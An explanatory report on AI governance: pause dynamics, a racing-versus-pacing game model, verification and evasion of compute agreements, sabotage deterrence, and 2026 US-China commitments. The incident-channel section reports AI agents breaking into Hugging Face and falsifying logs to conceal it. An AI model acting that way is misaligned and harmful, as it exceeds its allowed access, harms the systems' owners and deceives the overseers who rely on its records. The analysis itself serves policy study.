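Suppose the United States and China stop training more capable models for two years, while a third state with its own large data centres carries on. If that state is 15 months behind and keeps its current pace, it will catch up after 15 months and begin to advance the frontier. The other two would then have to decide whether to continue a pause that no longer held the frontier back.

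As with a pause by one state, the value of an agreement that one state stays out of depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose there are three states, and each one that races has an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 39% if all three race and 15% if only the outsider does, so the agreement is worth a great deal even without the third state. But if only the first state to build superintelligence can cause a catastrophe, the agreement mainly changes which state that is.

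A club could slow the outsider by cutting off its supply of new chips. Suppose the outsider needs 40 units of compute to match the level at which the members have stopped, and its present chips supply 10 units a year. If it could double its stock of chips every year, it would catch up in two years and three months. A ban on new chips would make that four years, a delay of 21 months.

Better algorithms reduce that gain. If they double each chip's capability every year, the outsider needs 21 months with new chips and 27 months without them, so the ban delays it by only six months.

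The ban also requires the cooperation of the countries that make the chips and the machines used to produce them. If Taiwan or the Netherlands stayed out of the agreement, it could cut off the members' supply instead, though American export rules already limit what its companies can do. A ban on AI products would hurt an Emirati company that sold computing abroad, but a military laboratory would have no customers to lose.

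A club built around two large states is therefore better at dealing with smaller outsiders than with either founder. If one founder left, the remaining market might be too small to bring it back. The founders stay mainly because they want to avoid racing each other again.

### Two competitors and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh study whether that prospect can be enough. In their model, two companies each choose at every moment how fast to raise their capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge sets a threshold that rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1.

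The risk of disaster begins when the leading company passes the threshold, and it may grow as capability moves further ahead of safety. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up.

A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. With α at 20% a year, β at 10% and *g* at one half, profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. When racing carries a constant yearly risk λ, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

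- lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 5%
- upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)α = 10%

**Below 5%, only racing is stable.** The extra growth from racing together is worth more than the risk. A company that races is also sure to do at least as well as if both raced, because a slower rival would raise its profits without adding risk. It therefore has no reason to accept a slower pace.

**When the risk is between 5% and 10%, either both companies slowing down or both racing is stable.** A company that slows down alone loses 10 points of growth. If both slow down, each loses 5 points, because its rival's slower progress makes up for half of the loss. At a risk of 7%, each company therefore wants to slow down if the other does and to race if it doesn't.

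**Above 10%, only pacing is stable.** The leading company would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival never does, because the risk it avoids outweighs the growth it loses.

A leader that slows down alone may lose little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where racing and holding back are both stable outcomes, a leader whose rival keeps racing still prefers to race, but it would earn only about 1.5% less over time if it slowed down than if it raced from the start.

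Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 4%, because keeping pace with safety means giving up less growth. If rivalry is fiercer, with β at 18% instead of 10% and *g* back at one half, the lower cutoff falls to 1% but the upper one stays at 10%. Fierce rivals gain little from advancing together, so they lose little by slowing down together, but each still has as much to fear from slowing down alone.

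An agreement is also more likely to work if the companies make it before they get far ahead of what they can control. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

### When new models stay hidden

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a company can race undetected until it releases its new model. Its rival can then only match its speed, so the company's lead is permanent.

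With the original numbers and a discount rate of 15% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits on how long models can stay hidden before pacing breaks down:

| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | Longest delay at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| **Below 5%** | Pacing never lasts |
| **5.5%** | 1.0 years |
| **6%** | 2.1 years |
| **7%** | 4.7 years |
| **9%** | 14.1 years |
| **10% or more** | Any delay |

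These delays are long because the growth rates are modest. If growth, risk and the discount rate were all ten times as high, each delay would be a tenth as long, and the 4.7-year delay would fall to less than six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could help by revealing internal progress before a release.

The model fits rival states less well than companies. Governments want military power as well as profits, and a pause might speed up safety research, which in the model always advances at the same rate. A third competitor that never slowed down would matter even more, because it would eventually set the frontier, and pacing by the other two would no longer remove the risk.

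### What inspectors would have to establish

Between states, the length of the delay depends on verification, which is how each side checks that the other is keeping the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that a country used its declared chips as it claimed, and that it has no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres.

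| What inspectors need to know | What could tell them | How a country could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the chips are** | Sales records, satellite images, spies, whistleblowers | Smuggling chips or spreading them over small sites |
| **Whether a large training run is under way** | Power meters, devices that monitor traffic between chips, security features in the chips | Splitting the run between sites or disguising it as ordinary use |
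| **What unreleased models can do** | Tests of declared models, interviews with staff | Keeping a model secret |

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods for checking compliance. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that silences its employees. The other three rely on security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters.

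Inspectors could combine power meters with spot checks. A country would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would rerun selected parts on a small set of chips that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the records would probably be accurate. The meters would then show whether the data centre had used more electricity than the declared work required.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify an agreement with confidence, but expect all three technical methods to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. Some versions of the external devices could fit existing chips. Features inside the chips could reveal more, but the inspected country might distrust a foreign chip designer, and the inspectors might distrust a domestic one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that a treaty body needs different things from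 such hardware than a domestic regulator does. A regulator can send police into a data centre, while a treaty's inspectors may face a state that is itself hiding the work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a country could hide a large training run by splitting it across several data centres that each look harmless. Better algorithms also let smaller sites do more. Limiting how fast chips can exchange data might help, because the chips could still run models for users but couldn't easily train a large model together. This approach has many drawbacks, including that it depends on how developers train models today.

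### How long a breach could stay hidden

Small errors in measurement could hide a lot of computing. China has about 2 million H100-equivalents if Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is right. Inspectors who could measure that total only to within 5% might miss the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, enough to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in a little over a day. Smuggled chips would be especially hard to count because their owners already have reason to hide them.

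Nobody has measured how quickly inspectors would discover a breach, but a hypothetical example shows how much using several methods could help. If one method has a 10% chance of exposing a secret project each month, the project has a 53% chance of staying hidden for six months. With three independent methods of the same strength, that chance falls to 15%. In Gan's example, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reached about 32%. A single method with a 10% monthly chance would pass that level after four months.

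Verification methods may not be fully independent, because a government that can intimidate whistleblowers can also coach the staff inspectors interview. A large data centre is harder to hide than the Soviet Union's biological weapons laboratories were, since 100,000 H100s and their cooling need well over 100 megawatts. But that power use can be detected only while the chips are running. A finished model is a set of files, so a country that trained one before inspections began could keep a copy indefinitely.

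### Enforcement by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of enforcement that doesn't need a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman treat the temptation to attack such a project as a danger of racing, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of attack as a deterrent.

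Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that frontier AI is easy to disrupt because it depends on huge data centres, a fragile chip supply chain and companies with poor security. States would escalate in steps, starting with limited disruption to warn a rival before anyone attempted something worse. The main trigger would be fully autonomous AI research, the extreme form of recursive self-improvement.

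Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues point out that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose success is worth 10 to a state, the project costs 2, and stopping is worth 0. If the chance of sabotage is 70%, the project returns 3 on average, which leaves a gain of 1 after the cost. In this example, the threat works only if the chance of sabotage is above 80% or the attack also destroys other things the state values.

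Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would help even if it failed to stop a determined state. That state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But protected data centres would be harder to sabotage later.

David Abecassis, another critic, thinks autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to react, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months to years. Even with more time, to react a government would have to know what was happening inside a foreign company. Rehman and colleagues fear that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack a project that posed no immediate threat.

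That danger grows with the number of states. If three rivals watched the same project, and each had an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the project had crossed the line, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14% a year. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that races to superintelligence create this risk with or without their proposal, and that clearer signals and inspections would reduce it. This is a good argument for inspections, but it also means the threat is safest where states can already see what their rivals are doing.

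The threat of attack could still restrain an outsider that a club can't, such as a military laboratory with its own stock of chips. It might also persuade states to accept inspections, since a government that can show its data centres are harmless gives others less reason to attack them. But inspections would also show potential attackers exactly where those data centres are.

### Whether China would keep its side

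Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that any treaty would bind the United States far more than China, because American courts and agencies would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party could exempt its own projects. They believe Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because a country that is behind gains when the leader slows down. They recommend that the United States deny China chips and other inputs and advance as quickly as possible.

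Their historical examples are German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms-control treaties. The Soviet biological weapons programme also supports their argument. They add that a treaty can stop the complying side from learning about the banned technology while the cheating side continues to learn.

In a preliminary paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Ali Dasdan compares AI with weapons that states have managed to limit and reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion. One reason he gives is that the AI field is easy to enter, but this is hard to reconcile with frontier AI's dependence on chips from a single Taiwanese company.

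The German example is weaker than it looks because other governments knew about the violations, as Dodge and Hochberg themselves say, but lacked the will to respond. Better inspections would not have helped, but it might have helped if the agreement's members had been ready to resume what they had given up. The biological weapons convention had the opposite weakness, since it had no inspections through which members could learn that they needed to respond.

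Dodge and Hochberg also claim that effective verification is impossible because AI models are proprietary. Baker and colleagues are working on methods meant to check a model without revealing it. Most of those methods are unfinished, so the sceptics have the stronger argument about a treaty signed today, but they have less support for the claim that verification can never work. Their own policy also depends on knowing where advanced chips go, and any success in tracking chips for export controls would help treaty inspectors too.

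The larger the United States' lead, the more evasion it could tolerate. Suppose both countries agree to stop when the United States is six months ahead, and China secretly continues at full speed. If the United States discovers the breach after four months, it still leads by two months and can start again. If discovery takes nine months, China is three months ahead. China would have no such margin if the United States cheated, because China would start behind and fall further back every month.

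## What governments have agreed so far

How quickly inspectors could catch a cheat is still a hypothetical question, because the United States and China have not agreed to limit anything that inspectors could measure. To judge what they have agreed, it helps to separate the kinds of promise that governments can make about AI:

- **Exchanging information**, for example about risks or ways of testing models.
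- **Warning each other of incidents**, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control.
- **Setting shared standards** for developers, such as a test before each release.
- **Limiting development**, for example by capping the compute for a training run.

A government can keep one of these promises without doing what the others would require. For example, it could explain its testing methods to a rival, report an escaped model within the hour, and make its companies pass an agreed test, and one of those companies could still begin a training run ten times larger than its last. Only a limit on the size of training runs would prevent that, but a limit alone would not oblige the government to tell anyone about an escaped model.

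### The September 2026 texts

US and Chinese officials met once on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to South China Morning Post (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held the first round in September as part of their trade talks.

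Both governments published their commitments after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later in September. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one contains the same two commitments in nearly the same words. The next exchange is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

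The two governments also differ on what to call the technology. The White House says both leaders agreed on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording. The Chinese text still refers to AI.

The two commitments cover information and warnings. Neither sets a standard for developers or limits what they may build.

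### What the incident channel would need

Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on how serious an incident would have to be for the two countries to use the channel. Paul Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan expects the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

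Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal duty to do so, though California has one for the largest developers. Even under a strict duty, a company cannot warn anyone before it knows what has happened. The Hugging Face attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had falsified logs to hide their activity.

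A working channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American AI agent accidentally disabled a Chinese power station, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not an attack. But to be convincing, the Americans might have to reveal sensitive details about the model. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

The arrangement does not include other countries. VOA reports that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal. Australia would not have received a warning about the breach through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

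### What the two sides say about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not set a shared standard, since each government could ignore what it learned.

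After the meeting, Bessent announced a more ambitious result on CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. But at one point he said the agreement covered "any military decisions", and at another he said only that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. Under the narrower version, a general could approve an operation and then let an AI system choose hundreds of targets.

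Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, gives a similar warning in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He says commanders under pressure may come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. VOA also reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

The official Chinese account, published in Chinese by Xinhua, does not mention military decisions. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but he was speaking about AI in general, and the account does not present his remarks as a joint commitment. The agreement it reports is an action plan for the wider relationship.

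The omission does not prove that Xi refused. Bessent attended the meeting, so he was well placed to know what the presidents said, but he also had reason to make the trip sound successful. When President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written accounts. Bessent's claim is much broader, and so far only the American side has made it.

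The evidence for an agreement on guardrails is weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish them. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would require, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would work, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention guardrails. Neither government has published details, so it is unclear whether the guardrails would be warnings, standards or limits.

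It is also unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting replaced the November round of the AI dialogue. The Chinese account doesn't describe it as part of the dialogue.

### Where both governments stand on slowing down

The US government opposes a slowdown. Trump asked American companies not to slow AI development, so that the country would stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that hours before Trump met Xi in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. In Shenzhen he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

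At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, Trump also urged American communities to accept data centres and said he would penalise companies that tried to build them abroad. He has therefore changed his position on rules for AI but still wants it developed quickly. Some rules are compatible with that aim. A promise to keep humans in charge of military operations, for example, would not delay the training of new models.

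China speaks more favourably of international rules. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China also wants the United Nations to have a central role. But Wang did not propose slower development, and China's plans call for much faster adoption. The two governments disagree most clearly about who should write the rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

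Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on, VOA reports. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the American frontier in AI to believe it can catch up, but that the talks could still build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

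Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires in January. They seem unlikely to agree to limit AI development there, since the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The trade dispute could also damage the AI dialogue, because the dialogue began within the trade talks and Bessent has a leading role in both.

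### The AI summits

The international AI summits have attracted more countries over time, but the promises made at them have remained voluntary. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 put more emphasis on spreading the benefits of AI, and more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it. This pattern fits Barrett's finding that broad agreements tend to be shallow.

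At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies rather than states made the promise that comes closest to a limit. Sixteen developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them, and no one can penalise it for continuing. Companies can also easily revise such promises, as Anthropic, one of the sixteen, did when it dropped its own pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did.

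### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research in a yearly report but cannot recommend particular policies, and its work excludes military AI. The dialogue is open to all UN members, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a data centre or punish a state. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

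China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal focused on coordination between national policies and access to AI for developing countries. It did not include a cap on training or a system of inspections, so joining would not have required a state to slow its AI development.

### Middle powers

The EU comes closest to a working coalition of middle-sized states, with 27 members and the power to fine companies that break its AI Act. The Act sets safety duties but does not limit how capable a model may become.

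The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 members, has also written a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect and binds only the states that ratify it. It does not cover national defence, and states can exempt activities that protect their national security.

Other plans for middle powers are still proposals. One, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is for these countries to develop advanced AI together. Members could agree to build it more slowly than they would alone, but two larger rivals would remain outside the arrangement.

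### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit.

The accord is a domestic arrangement because the only parties are the US president and American companies. No foreign government promised anything in return, and Chinese developers have no duties under it. It also doesn't limit the speed of development, so a company could pass its audit and immediately start a training run twice as large. An auditor's criticism might persuade a board to delay a model, but the company would still make the decision. If the auditors kept reliable records of training runs, inspectors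 could later use them to help verify an international agreement.

### Which commitments bind, and which restrain development

| Commitment | Is it binding? | Who checks it? | Does it restrain development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US–China dialogue** | No, a political promise | Nobody | No |
| **US–China incident channel** | No, a political promise | Nobody; "incident" is undefined | No |
| **Human control of military decisions (2026)** | No written text; claimed by the US side | Nobody | No, it concerns use |
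| **US–China guardrails** | No published text | Unknown | Unknown |
| **AI summit declarations** | No | Nobody | No |
| **Seoul company commitments** | No | Mainly the companies themselves | Only if a company finds that it can't meet its own thresholds |
| **UN panel and dialogue** | No duties on AI developers | Not applicable | No |
| **China's proposed organisation** | No duties in the 2025 proposal | No inspections proposed | No |
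| **EU AI Act** | Yes, for companies selling in the EU | The Commission and national authorities | No cap; safety duties may delay a release |
| **Council of Europe treaty** | Yes, for states that ratify it, once it takes effect | The member states, through reports and meetings | No cap |
| **White House Accord** | No | External auditors | No |
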